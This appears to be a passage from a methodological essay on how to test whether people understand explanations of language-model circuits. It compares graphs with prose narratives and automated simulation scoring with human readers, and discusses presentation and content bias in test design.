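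Ratings seem most informative about whether readers can follow what an explanation states. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four kinds of explanation and found that people's ratings of how easy each was to understand matched how well they grasped its explicit content. But readers of the explanations rated easiest did badly on questions about information those explanations left out. Readers might likewise find Anthropic's summary of the Dallas circuit very clear and never suspect that it omits the shortcut.

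*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites research in which people's impression of how explainable a system was correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy. Baer and colleagues also found that self-ratings were an unreliable guide to accuracy.

An average rating for a whole explanation is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Readers' comments on particular passages are more useful, because a writer can act on them. If six of ten readers mark the phrase about "state" as unclear, the phrase probably needs rewriting, whatever their test scores. A lack of marks is much weaker evidence that readers understood the explanation.

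### How simulation scoring works

Simulation scoring is the most common automated grade for descriptions of a model's internal parts. It puts a language model in the place of the reader. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 for single neurons, and Arora and colleagues extended it to the supernodes of a circuit:

1. A program measures how much each token in a set of prompts contributes to a supernode's activity.
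2. One language model, the explainer, sees the prompts with the most influential tokens marked, and writes a description of what activates the supernode.
3. Another language model, the simulator, sees the description and the unmarked prompts, and predicts a number for every token.
4. The score is the correlation between the simulator's predictions $p_i$ and the measurements $m_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2 \, \sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}.$$

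A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the measurements, and 0 means that they don't track the measurements at all. Arora and colleagues generate several descriptions and keep the one with the highest score. They also score a second description, of the supernode's effect on the output, by having the simulator predict how much the supernode promotes or suppresses each of the most likely next words.

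Suppose the tokens "the", "containing", "Dallas" and "state" contribute 0, 0, 8 and 2 to the Texas supernode. A simulator given the description "responds to cities in Texas" might predict 0, 0, 10 and 0. The score is 0.97, although the description omits "state". A human reader who learned about the circuit from this description would fail the retention item about which word helps "Dallas" activate Texas.

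In the terms used for human tests, simulation scoring is a prediction test marked against the model key. Like other prediction tests, it doesn't need a judge.

### Automated descriptions and groups of features

Arora and colleagues used the method to compare an expert's descriptions with a language model's for eight supernodes built by hand in Llama's Dallas circuit. These are some of the scores.

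| Supernode | Input: expert | Input: model | Output: expert | Output: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The model did about as well as the expert at describing inputs and much better at describing outputs. But its scores are for the best of 20 descriptions, and the same simulator both picked and scored the best one. The simulator for inputs is a language model trained for this task, so it may make good use of wording that would puzzle a person. The scores also come from prompts the explainer had seen, so they don't show whether a description would hold on new ones.

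A description can also mislead readers about what a group of features does. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that often led Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. When they switched off a group automatically labelled "urgent medication reminders", harmful answers fell from 28 per cent to none. But they suspect that the group is involved in following instructions in general. Someone who had only the label would think the group was specific to medicine.

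Patel and colleagues automated the grouping of features into supernodes. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describes each feature from five passages that activate it and from the words it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges duplicates and drops irrelevant groups. To grade the result, a language model reads a supernode's description and tries to pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to the supernode. In a second task, it tries to pick the five passages out of ten that activate the supernode.

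| Grouping | Finds the feature | Finds the passages |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| By GPT-5 mini (top 50 features) | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| At random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

On 15 graphs that people had also annotated, the automatic groups look better than the human ones on the feature task. The comparison probably favours the automatic groups, though, because GPT-5 mini groups features with similar descriptions, which the feature task rewards. People also consider the prompt and the surrounding features, and may group features with different descriptions because they do the same job on that prompt.

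The method finds the important parts of simple circuits. For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, it produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. On arithmetic, however, Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to capture the circuit's known structure.

All these scores assess only the boxes in a diagram, not the arrows between them, so an explanation with excellent labels could get every causal link wrong and its score would not drop.

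### A language model as the reader of an explanation

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) comes closer to comparing formats. A model answers a question about a passage of text, and GPT-5 mini then predicts the model's answer to a different question about the same passage, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one. The explanation's score is the gain in accuracy, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment with people. The figures below are averages for three models with seven or eight billion parameters, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

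| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exact predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 21.5 |
| Fixed template quoting the most influential sentence | 13.8 |
| The model's own justification after it answered | 3.5 |
| Fluent rewriting of the most influential evidence | 2.1 |
| Fixed template naming the most influential token | −0.3 |

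Fluent prose helped GPT-5 mini little, but a stiff template that quoted a whole sentence helped it a lot. If human readers are similar, making a circuit narrative more fluent will not make it more useful unless it also contains the right information.

A high gain doesn't necessarily come from understanding the model. Hong and Roth also used one model's reasoning to predict other models' answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama 3 itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the others. So perhaps three-quarters of the gain came from help with the passage, just as a reader can predict "Sacramento" from knowing geography.

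The choice of automated reader also matters. In a second test, Hong and Roth trained small models to imitate the target's answers, with and without its explanations, and measured how much the explanations helped. The two tests gave largely similar results for step-by-step reasoning, but their results for the templates were weakly or even negatively correlated. Each correlation is based on only a few values, so the disagreement may be partly due to chance. Still, two automated readers that give different results can't both predict a human reader's results well, and Hong and Roth treat the match with human readers as an open question.

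### A checklist for circuit narratives

Automated grading can also fail to measure understanding at all. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) presents a system that describes GPT-2 small's name circuit in a sentence or two. Over 30 prompts, descriptions written by a language model scored 99 per cent for quality, and those from a fixed template scored 60 per cent.

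The score is the average of five checks: whether the text mentions specific attention heads, actual attention percentages, the model's prediction, the person who receives the object, and the person who gives it. On a prompt where John gives Mary a drink, the prediction and the recipient are both "Mary", so that one word passes two checks. The template failed two others because it gave no percentages and never mentioned John. Mahale could have raised it to full marks by adding a percentage and John's name.

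The checks don't test whether the explanation is true or whether anyone can follow it. The model-written example correctly states that head L9H9 gives Mary 66.5 per cent of its attention, but a sentence that assigned the 66.5 per cent to John would score just as well, and so would a list of the head, the number and the two names. Mahale measured faithfulness separately and found that switching off the cited heads removed only 22 per cent of the model's preference for the right name on average, which is another sign of backup heads. No human readers took part, which Mahale lists as a limitation. The 99 per cent score therefore shows that the narratives contained certain details, but not what a reader would learn from them.

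### Grading against published explanations

Comparing an automated explanation with one that experts have published looks like a safer approach. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tried it on six circuits. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments on each component and described its role, and GPT-5 judged which published description the agent's account matched. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but a closer look turned up several problems:

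- **The published answer may be doubtful.** Researchers had described one head as attending to the previous token. On 150 other passages, that token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time.
- **The grade ignores the quality of the research.** The agent designed its own experiments and revised its hypotheses, yet it scored about the same as a system that interpreted a fixed set of results in one go.
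- **The model may already know the answer.** Claude could list the heads of the name circuit and their roles without running any experiment, and GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering them.
- **The model may guess well.** For a circuit that keeps track of which object is in which box, Claude could suggest a mechanism close to the published one without having clearly memorised it.

The agent's performance on the name circuit dropped sharply when random noise made up more than 70 per cent of its experimental results, so it was not relying on memory alone. Less noise had little effect, which could mean either that the agent remembered the circuit or that it could still detect the pattern in the results.

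The study proposes a way to check groupings of heads without a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On four of five tasks, groupings that did well on this check tended to match the experts' groupings. The check is a sensible test of whether the groups are real, but it does not grade the descriptions of them.

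Another way to avoid doubtful answers and memorisation is to use circuits whose workings are known in advance. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small models that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so each component's role was clear from the program. Two language models marked the agents' descriptions against those roles, and two people marked a sample of 68. Agreement between the human and automated marks, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.76 for descriptions of components and 0.80 for those of the whole task. The two people agreed with each other more closely, at 0.83 and 0.96.

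This is encouraging for using language models as graders. Given a good answer key, a model could probably mark readers' open answers to the transfer questions on the Dallas circuit, with people checking a sample. This is a much easier job than standing in for a reader, who has to work out the answers.

### When a model's score could replace a reader's

Automated readers are already useful for preparing a human test, because a language model can attempt every draft item before anyone recruits participants. If the model answers an item correctly without the explanation, general knowledge may be enough to answer it, and the examiner should review the item. Models know more than most people, so the final decision should rest on results from a human control group. If the model answers wrongly or inconsistently even when given the explanation, the wording or the answer key may be ambiguous. The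 examiner can also ask the model what a narrative leaves open, such as the meaning of "together" in the Dallas narrative.

To go further and replace human scores, researchers would have to give people and a language model the same test on the same explanations, and compare the average scores for each explanation. They should subtract the scores of a control group from both. Otherwise, the two could agree simply because some items are easy for everyone. They also have to allow for random error, which lowers any correlation they observe:

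$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{human}} \, R_{\text{model}}},$$

where each $R$ is the reliability of a set of average scores. With reliabilities of 0.7 for people and 0.9 for the model, even perfect underlying agreement would appear as a correlation of only 0.79.

A high correlation across circuits would still not be enough for comparing formats. People and models might both find the Dallas circuit easy and the arithmetic circuit hard, yet differ over whether a graph or a narrative explains either one better. A language model can read nine arrows as a list, while a person has to trace them across a page. The quantity to check is therefore the difference between formats on each circuit,

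$$D = \text{score with graph} - \text{score with narrative},$$

calculated once for people and once for the model. If the model's $D$ predicts the human $D$ on circuits that played no part in choosing the model or its instructions, researchers could use it to compare formats on thousands of circuits. They would need to repeat the check whenever they changed the model, the kind of question or the way they drew the graph.

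## Whether the test favours one format

The difference in scores between readers of a graph and readers of a narrative depends on the questions as well as the formats. Suppose an examiner shows some readers the Dallas diagram and others the Dallas narrative, then asks everyone to draw the arrows on a sheet of labelled boxes. Readers of the diagram will probably do better, because they have already seen the answer in almost the same form. If the examiner asks for a written summary instead, readers of the narrative can reuse its sentences. Neither result is strong evidence of which group understands the circuit better.

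A test can favour a format in two ways. Presentation bias comes from whether the questions use words or pictures and whether readers answer by writing, drawing or choosing. Content bias comes from what the questions ask about. A question about which features influence the "say Austin" feature is probably easier to answer from a diagram than from a paragraph, even if the examiner reads the question aloud. Asking the same question in several forms can reduce presentation bias, but content bias needs a different remedy because the question's subject stays the same.

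### Questions in words and questions in pictures

Memory research gives a reason to expect presentation bias. In 1973 the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson proposed the principle of encoding specificity, which holds that people recognise what they have learned more easily if the test contains the same cues as the lesson. As a result, Dwyer and Dwyer explain in *Effect of Presentation Mode and Students' Prior Knowledge on Achievement*, if students learn from pictures and the test contains only words, their scores may greatly underestimate what they learned.

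A purely verbal recall test could miss what a circuit graph adds. A reader of the Dallas graph may remember its layout, with lines from "Texas" and "say a capital" meeting at "say Austin" and another line from "Dallas" that bypasses "Texas". To get marks for writing down the steps, this reader has to turn each line into a sentence, and may leave out one that is awkward to describe, while a reader of the narrative already has the sentences. Accepting any wording, as the retention items for this circuit do, doesn't help a reader who remembers a line but never writes it down. Asking readers to complete a diagram would reveal that knowledge, but readers of the narrative would then have the extra work of turning sentences into arrows.

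Verbal tests can show the benefit of pictures. The students Mayer tested wrote their answers in words, and those who had seen pictures still solved more problems.

Brünken, Steinbacher and colleagues (2001), in *Mentale Modelle und Effekte der Präsentations- und Abrufkodalität beim Lernen mit Multimedia*, tested the effect of matching the test's format to the learning material's in two experiments with 42 and 40 people. In each, one group learned from pictures and the other from text. The groups did equally well on a test of factual knowledge that didn't require a mental model. A test of procedural knowledge did require one, and it included both pictorial and textual items. Learning from pictures helped on this test mainly when the items were also pictorial. An examiner who used only the textual items might have concluded that the pictures added little. But with about 20 people per group,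 the experiments could have missed a moderate benefit on the textual items.

In *Pictures versus text*, Beagle had a larger group of 206 undergraduates study either pictures or text about the emerald ash borer, a beetle that kills ash trees, for one, two or four minutes. They then answered recognition and comprehension questions, some in pictures and some in text. After two or four minutes of study, each group outperformed the other on recognition questions in the format it had studied. After one minute, the picture group scored higher on recognition and comprehension combined, mostly because of the picture recognition questions. On comprehension questions alone, Beagle found no significant difference between the groups at any study time.

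Beagle's results suggest that presentation bias mostly affects retention items, so an examiner could avoid much of it by relying on questions that require reasoning. Brünken and colleagues' results make this less certain, because the form of the items mattered in their experiments even when people needed a mental model to answer. Beagle's transfer questions don't settle the matter. The text group did better on scenario questions, and the groups did about equally well on problem-solving. Scenarios are usually presented in words, so the text group's lead could partly be another effect of the test matching the format of the explanation.

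Dwyer and Dwyer's own experiment seems to give only mixed support for matching the test to the lesson. All 120 students received the same illustrated lesson on the human heart. Half read summaries as they went along, and the other half shaded parts of the drawings with coloured pencils. Some students in each half then took multiple-choice tests with verbal answers, while the others took versions with answers in drawings. Among students who had shaded drawings, those who took the visual tests scored higher on every measure. The form of the test made no significant difference to students who had read summaries.

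Dwyer and Dwyer conclude that shading helped students to remember the drawings and that the visual tests then supplied the right cues. But one test had only one version, in which everyone drew a heart and marked the positions of its parts, and the students who took the visual tests scored higher on it too. The visual tests may have helped them with their drawings, or this group of 30 may have learned more, in which case the form of the tests explains less of its lead.

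### Pictures that help everyone

A picture in a question can raise scores whatever people have studied. Schewior and Lindner (2026), in *Multimedia effects in testing*, combined the results of 42 studies. Pictures that showed what a question described improved performance by an effect size of 0.35, which means the average person who had them scored higher than about 64 per cent of people who had only words. Decorative pictures had no significant effect, and the effects of pictures that added information varied widely. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multimedia effect in problem solving*, found a similar average effect of 0.32 on accuracy.

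Pictures seem to help with both multiple-choice questions and written answers. *A multimedia effect for multiple-choice and constructed-response test items* reports that 575 fifth- and sixth-grade pupils did better on both types of science question, and felt more confident about their answers, when a picture accompanied the text. If a test scores readers' confidence as well as their predictions, diagrams in the questions will therefore probably affect both.

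None of this necessarily biases a comparison between circuit explanations. If diagrams in the questions help readers of the graph and readers of the narrative equally, the gap between the groups stays the same. Bias arises only if the diagrams help one group more. Writing $G$ for the average score of graph readers and $N$ for that of narrative readers, the quantity to check is the interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = (G_{\text{pictures}} - N_{\text{pictures}}) - (G_{\text{words}} - N_{\text{words}}).$$

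If graph readers lead by 10 points on questions with pictures and trail by 4 on questions in words, the interaction is 14 points. Research on test items with pictures mostly measures how much the pictures help people in general. Brünken et al. and Beagle provide more relevant evidence because they also varied what people had studied.

A picture in a circuit question can also give away information. Suppose an item shows the whole Dallas diagram and asks what happens when researchers switch off Texas. Readers of the narrative will see arrow 6 for the first time during the test and can use it in their answers. A picture item should therefore show only what the verbal version states, such as the boxes it names without their arrows.

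Verbal items that use labels from the diagram, such as "say Austin", can put readers of the narrative at a disadvantage. An examiner can write "the features that favour the word 'Austin'" instead.

### Two diagrams, two kinds of question

Content bias can remain even if every question takes a form that suits both groups. Schnotz and Bannert (2003) demonstrated this with a lesson on time zones in *Construction and interference in learning from multiple representation*. They randomly divided 60 university students into three groups of 20. All three read a text of about 2,750 words on a computer, and two also saw diagrams.

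One group's diagrams showed the Earth as a flat strip moving along a line of days and hours. The other group's diagrams showed the Earth from above the North Pole, as a disc rotating inside a ring of times and dates. The students answered 32 multiple-choice questions without looking back at the lesson. Sixteen were about time differences, such as the time in Los Angeles when it is 2 p.m. in Tokyo. The other 16 were about travelling round the world, such as why Magellan's sailors had the wrong day of the week when they got home.

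| Average number correct | Text and carpet diagrams | Text and circle diagrams | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time differences (16 items) | 9.05 | 7.20 | 10.30 |
| Travelling round the world (16 items) | 8.50 | 10.85 | 10.15 |
| All 32 items | 17.55 | 18.05 | 20.45 |

Readers given carpet diagrams did better on time differences, while those given circle diagrams did better on travelling round the world. The effect of the format depended on the kind of question, and this overall pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The evidence for each difference on its own is weaker. The circle group's lead on travel questions is just statistically significant (p = 0.049), but the carpet group's lead on time differences is not (p = 0.102).

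Both sets of diagrams contained everything a student needed to answer these questions, so for this test they were informationally equivalent. They differed in what Schnotz and Bannert call computational efficiency, which is how easily a person can extract an answer. Schnotz and Bannert think readers build mental models with the same structure as the diagram they saw. Someone who pictures a strip can count the hours between two cities, but may find it harder to see how a traveller who goes all the way round the world loses a day.

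The text-only group had the highest average score on time-difference questions, significantly above the circle group's (p = 0.009). Schnotz and Bannert infer that an unsuitable diagram can interfere with the mental model readers build from the text. Adding a diagram to a circuit narrative therefore may not improve it. Neither set of diagrams significantly improved scores on either kind of question, whereas Mayer found large benefits from adding pictures. Schnotz and Bannert suggest that pictures help only when readers have little prior knowledge and the picture suits the task. That could explain why their results differ from Mayer's, but their experiment did not compare readers with more and less prior knowledge. It also did not test diagrams alone, since every group had the text.

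Peter Bibby and Stephen Payne had found a similar reversal in *Internalization and the Use Specificity of Device Knowledge* (1993). People learned about a simple control panel from a table, a diagram or a list of procedures, all equivalent for the later tasks. Those given the table or diagram were faster to identify a faulty component, while those given the procedures were faster to notice a switch in the wrong position. These differences disappeared with practice, much as the benefit of an explanation did in Kieras and Bovair's second experiment.

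Researchers have found much the same in programming. According to Ainsworth and Van Labeke's *Using a Multi-Representational Design Framework to Develop and Evaluate a Dynamic Simulation*, Gilmore and Green conjectured in 1984 that people are most likely to do well when a notation arranges information in the way the problem requires (the "match-mismatch" conjecture). Experiments reported at the Psychology of Programming Interest Group's *13th Annual Workshop* (2001) support the conjecture for first-year students working with graphical programs.

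Diagrams are therefore not better in general. *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs* argues this about LabView, a language whose programs look like circuit diagrams. Ainsworth (2014), in *The multiple representations principle in multimedia learning*, adds that people often read exact values more efficiently from a table than from a graph.

### Connections and order in a circuit

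A question about a circuit such as "which features feed this one?" should suit a graph. To see what activates "say Austin", a reader can find one box and read off three incoming arrows, from Texas, "say a capital" and "Dallas". The narrative spreads the same three influences over several sentences, and the reader has to realise that its last clause, about "Dallas" directly making "Austin" more likely, belongs with the earlier ones. The graph's advantage should grow with the size of the circuit, because prose about a large circuit may describe two arrows into the same box several paragraphs apart.

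A question such as "in what order does this happen?" may favour readers of a narrative. The Dallas narrative gives the order in one sentence, from city to state and then from state to capital, so a reader only has to remember that sentence. A reader of the graph has to follow arrow 1 and then arrow 4, and see that they form a chain.

Prose can mislead readers about order, because it presents events one after another even when they do not happen in sequence. If an examiner asks whether Texas becomes active before "say a capital", a reader of the narrative may say yes because Texas comes first in the paragraph. The graph has no arrow between the two, and neither explanation shows which becomes active first. Questions about order may therefore favour readers of the narrative when the steps form a chain, and readers of the graph when the steps happen in parallel.

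Nobody appears to have tested these predictions on circuits. If they are right, an examiner could decide which format scores higher by choosing how many questions of each kind to ask. Suppose graph readers answer 80 per cent of connection questions and 50 per cent of order questions correctly, while narrative readers answer 60 and 70 per cent. These percentages and the scores in the table are invented.

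| 20-item test (invented scores) | Graph | Narrative | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 connection items, 5 order items | 14.5 | 12.5 | Graph |
| 10 connection items, 10 order items | 13.0 | 13.0 | Neither |
| 5 connection items, 15 order items | 11.5 | 13.5 | Narrative |

The readers' understanding is the same in every row. The total for the test with equal numbers does not show two differences of 20 percentage points each, though that test may look the fairest.

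An examiner can calculate the mix at which the winner changes. If the graph leads by $a$ on each connection item and the narrative leads by $b$ on each order item, the two formats tie when the share of connection items is

$$w^* = \frac{b}{a + b}.$$

In the invented example, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.2, so $w^*$ is one half. The same calculation works for Schnotz and Bannert's diagrams. The carpet group led by 1.85 on time differences and the circle group by 2.35 on travelling round the world, so the two groups would tie if 56 per cent of the questions were about time differences. The test had 16 questions of each kind, and the circle group had the higher total. If it had instead had 20 on time differences and 12 on travel, with the same success rates, the carpet group would have led by 17.7 to 17.1.

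### Using both forms, a third form or weights

An examiner can measure presentation bias by writing every question in two versions, one in words and one with a diagram, and giving each reader half of the questions in each form. The study of 575 pupils used a balanced design of this kind. The examiner then reports four average scores, for graph readers and narrative readers on each form. If graph readers score higher on both forms, a match between test and explanation can't fully explain their advantage. If each group scores higher only on the form that resembles its explanation, the examiner should report that result rather than hide it by combining the scores from both forms.

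However, interactions are hard to detect. If each reader took only one form of the test, detecting an interaction as large as the overall gap between formats would take four times as many readers as detecting the gap. Giving every reader both forms reduces the number needed, because differences in general ability between readers largely cancel out when the examiner compares each reader's two scores.

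Another option is to test both groups in a third form that neither has studied, such as a grid with a row and a column for each feature, where readers tick the features that each one influences. However, a third form may still favour one group. A grid of ticks is close to a list of arrows, so graph readers would have less to convert, and a spoken interview would probably suit narrative readers.

Ainsworth and Van Labeke cite many studies in which learners found it hard to translate between representations. A test in a third form could therefore measure skill in translating more than it measures understanding. It may also suit some readers better than others. *Why looking isn't always seeing* concludes that differences between textual and visual representations of software depend mainly on how well each supports the conventions that experts expect.

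Asking readers to choose the model's next word after an intervention is probably the best third form for circuits, because the answer is neither an arrow nor an account of the steps, and because overseers care about the model's output. But this doesn't remove content bias, since questions about outputs may still depend more on information that one format makes easy to find.

To deal with content bias, an examiner has to decide what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour may mostly need to know which features feed which others. A reviewer who wants to know whether the model memorised an answer needs to know the route it took. The examiner can estimate how often the intended readers face each kind of task, and weight the items accordingly:

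$$\text{overall difference} = \sum_k w_k \,(G_k - N_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of task $k$ and the weights add up to 1. The examiner should set the weights before seeing any scores, since it would otherwise be easy to choose weights that produce a preferred winner.

It would be better to base the weights for each kind of question on the decisions people have to make, such as whether to trust an answer or which feature to suppress, than on the questions they ask when they study circuits. People who work with graphs all day may ask mainly the questions that graphs answer well. Rare tasks can also be important. An overseer may rarely need to know about a shortcut like arrow 9, but missing it could be a serious mistake. Publishing separate scores for each kind of question lets other people apply their own weights.

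### Whether a neutral test exists

A sceptic could argue that these remedies only replace one bias with another, because no test is neutral. A question's form and subject both affect how easily a reader can answer it from a graph or from a narrative, so whoever chooses the questions influences the result.

Choosing questions that are equally easy in both formats does not help. Kunda, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University, studies how to measure whether people tend to think visually or verbally. On Kunda's account, a fair test of this based only on behaviour needs a task that people can solve equally well either way. That requirement makes sense for finding out which way a person thinks, but it would defeat the purpose of comparing explanations. An examiner who kept only the questions on which graph and narrative readers scored equally would find no difference between the formats,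 however large the real one was.

A test of explanation formats has to be relevant to a purpose, and a relevant test can favour one format. If an engineer's work consists mostly of finding out which components feed into which, a graph that makes this easy is a better explanation for that engineer. Removing the questions about connections to be fair to the narrative would make the test less useful. This reasoning rarely justifies presentation bias, where a format leads only when the test looks like the explanation. Few people need to redraw a diagram from memory in their work, so such a lead has little practical value.

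This answer requires people to agree on the purpose. When they don't, a format that scores higher on every kind of question still has the higher total, however the questions are weighted. In Schnotz and Bannert's results, the group given text alone had a higher average than the group given text with carpet diagrams on both kinds of question. No mix of those questions would put the carpet group ahead on these averages, although neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison between text alone and text with circle diagrams depends on the mix, because the circle group would be ahead only if fewer than about 18 per cent of the questions were about time differences. An examiner who finds a similar reversal between a circuit graph and a narrative can report the share at which they tie, so that people can choose between them based on their own work.

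## What a fair comparison must hold equal

Even when the questions favour neither diagrams nor prose, one group of readers can outscore another because it was given more facts, more time, or better instruction in how to read the page. Eidt and Feldhus's evaluation of their web application, ELIA, is the study that comes closest to testing readers of circuit explanations. It had one version of each explanation and no comparison group, which is one reason its results are hard to interpret.

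### High scores in the ELIA study

Eidt and Feldhus's 18 students averaged between 95 and 100 per cent, and their scores did not correlate significantly with their experience with language models. Eidt and Feldhus took this as evidence that the application had lowered barriers for beginners. Only one of the application's three pages showed a circuit graph with its machine-written explanation, so just three of the nine questions were about circuits.

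An average score of 95 per cent on nine questions means less than half a mistake per person. Even if the experts understood the circuit far better than the novices, they could not have outscored them by even half a mark on average.

The sample was also too small to rule out a real effect of experience. More experienced people tended to score higher (r = 0.30), but with 18 people a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant. The plausible values for the correlation run from about −0.2 to 0.7, a range that includes both no effect and a large one.

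In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested 240 people on causal graphs about education and the economy. Half saw the graphs with a plain text and half saw them with a story. More than three-quarters answered all six questions correctly, a ceiling effect that a larger sample would not have removed. The main analysis was consistent with anything from the story cutting the odds of a correct answer to a third to multiplying them by seven. A second analysis, which averages over readers, found a modest advantage for the story.

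The missing comparison group matters most for the choice of format. All 18 of Eidt and Feldhus's participants had both the graph and the prose, so we don't know how they would have scored with only one or neither. In interviews, participants often said the main circuit graph was overwhelming, yet they got almost every question right, which suggests that the questions did not depend on the hard parts of the graph. They also frequently relied on the facilitator for context, so some of their understanding may have come from the facilitator rather than the application.

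### The nearest comparisons

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of the same circuit presented as a graph, as a narrative and as both. The reader tests that Barez and colleagues propose would compare having an explanation with having none, rather than compare formats.

Experiments comparing text with diagrams for other kinds of explanation have had mixed results. Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, found that people understood a recommender system significantly better from text than from graphs, although interviewees had said they wanted graphs. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, gave 204 people a language model's reasons for its answers, either as text or as a diagram of arguments. Compared with people given text, those given the diagram followed the model's wrong answers 14 percentage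 points less often on verbal puzzles, but rejected its correct answers 19 points more often on visual puzzles.

The tasks and measures differ too much to show why the results conflict. Wang, Ma and colleagues measured whether people trusted the model at the right times, which is not the same as understanding its reasons. But their method of generating both versions from a single map of the argument is a good one to follow for circuits.

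### An inventory of the circuit

For a circuit, the equivalent of that map is an inventory of every node and link, with each link's strength and sign (whether it raises or lowers the activity of its target). The examiner then checks each version of the explanation against this inventory, a check the three Dallas explanations would not pass.

| Inventory item | Graph | Narrative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
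| Links 1–3, from the words of the prompt | Shown | Stated | Shown and stated |
| Links 4–8, from Texas and "say a capital" to the answer | Shown separately | Merged into "lead to 'Austin'" | Shown and stated separately |
| Link 9, the shortcut | Shown | Stated | Shown and stated |
| The "say Austin" features | Shown | Missing | Shown and stated |
| Signs | Not marked | Mostly stated ("activates", "more likely") | Mostly stated |
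| Strengths | Not marked | One hint ("some help") | One hint |

If readers of the graph did better on questions about "say Austin", that could be because the narrative never mentions it. Readers of the narrative have an advantage on questions about whether an effect is positive or negative, which can be hard to tell from a graph. In a second study, Deng and colleagues watched 24 people use a causal graph and two texts, and 20 of them turned to the plainer text to check details such as directions and conditions. One participant explained that the arrow alone did not show the effect's sign.

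A narrative that matches the graph link for link could run as follows.

> "Dallas" and "state" each activate the model's representation of Texas. "Capital" activates features that favour the names of capitals in general. The Texas representation and the capital features each activate a third group of features, which favours the word "Austin". "Dallas" also activates this group without going through Texas. The Texas representation, the capital features and the "Austin" group each make the answer "Austin" more likely. Any other links were too weak to include.

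The graph would need a plus sign on each arrow to match the prose. The prose no longer contains the ambiguous word "together", and its last sentence states what readers of a diagram can infer from a missing arrow.

The software that Eidt and Feldhus used to check claims could do part of this work. A language model first splits an explanation into separate claims, and it also judges those that are too vague for a program to compare with the data. But this method measures only the first of two things that an examiner needs to know:

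$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims the inventory supports}}{\text{claims in the text}}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{inventory items the text conveys}}{\text{items in the inventory}}.$$

The original Dallas narrative could pass a check of its claims with almost no changes, yet it states only four of the nine links separately, a coverage of 44 per cent. To measure coverage, the examiner has to check in the other direction, looking for each inventory item in the text. Deng and colleagues did this for both of their texts. Their software confirmed that every link appeared with the right direction and numbers, and researchers then read the results. The team also kept each pair of texts within 10 per cent of the same length.

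The vaguer claims need a human judge. ELIA's checker, for example, approved the statement that high activity in the last layers suggests the model is confident in its answer. It based this on a general principle that late layers combine information, which is not evidence about confidence.

A writer might object that the matched narrative is worse than the original because it is stiff and has lost the sentence summarizing the main finding, that the model works in two steps. Selecting and interpreting are much of what prose is good for, so a narrative without them doesn't represent prose fairly. The examiner can restore the summary sentence if it also appears as a caption under the graph. Matched versions test the effect of the format. Finding out which kind of publication serves readers better, for whatever reason, requires a separate experiment with typical published versions. Even matched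 versions will differ in order and emphasis, so Deng and colleagues treat their results as applying to each text as a whole. Some of these differences are part of the format itself, as with Schnotz and Bannert's two sets of diagrams, which were equivalent for the test but still led to different scores.

### Equal accuracy

Versions that share an inventory also share its mistakes, so they are equally accurate, but the same mistake may do more harm in one format than in another. In *Graphionale*, the diagram helped people resist wrong answers to verbal puzzles. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared textual, visual and combined explanations of AI advice to clinicians. When the advice was wrong, clinicians made much worse decisions with textual explanations than with visual ones. If a circuit explanation is wrong about the model, readers of the graph might therefore score higher on the model key because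 they believed less of the explanation.

An examiner who marks against the model key should know where the circuit is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that many natural circuits miss most of the model's errors, which makes this difficult. The small circuits that Khan and colleagues used are safer because their workings are known, and they come with 163 descriptions of what individual components do. The examiner could give some readers a correct explanation and others one with a single false link, using the same link in the graph and the narrative, and compare how much the false link reduces understanding in each format. However, these circuits are probably tidier than anything in a production model.

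### Time, training and interactivity

Mayer describes a comparison of computer and booklet lessons that differed in more than the medium. Across several experiments, students averaged 7.5 good solutions to problems after learning from a computer and 7.3 after learning from a booklet. The booklets contained several hundred words, some of them irrelevant, and students read them once, whereas the computer lesson contained only the essentials and ran three times. Mayer concludes that the effect of the medium cannot be separated from the effects of the content and the conditions of study using these figures.

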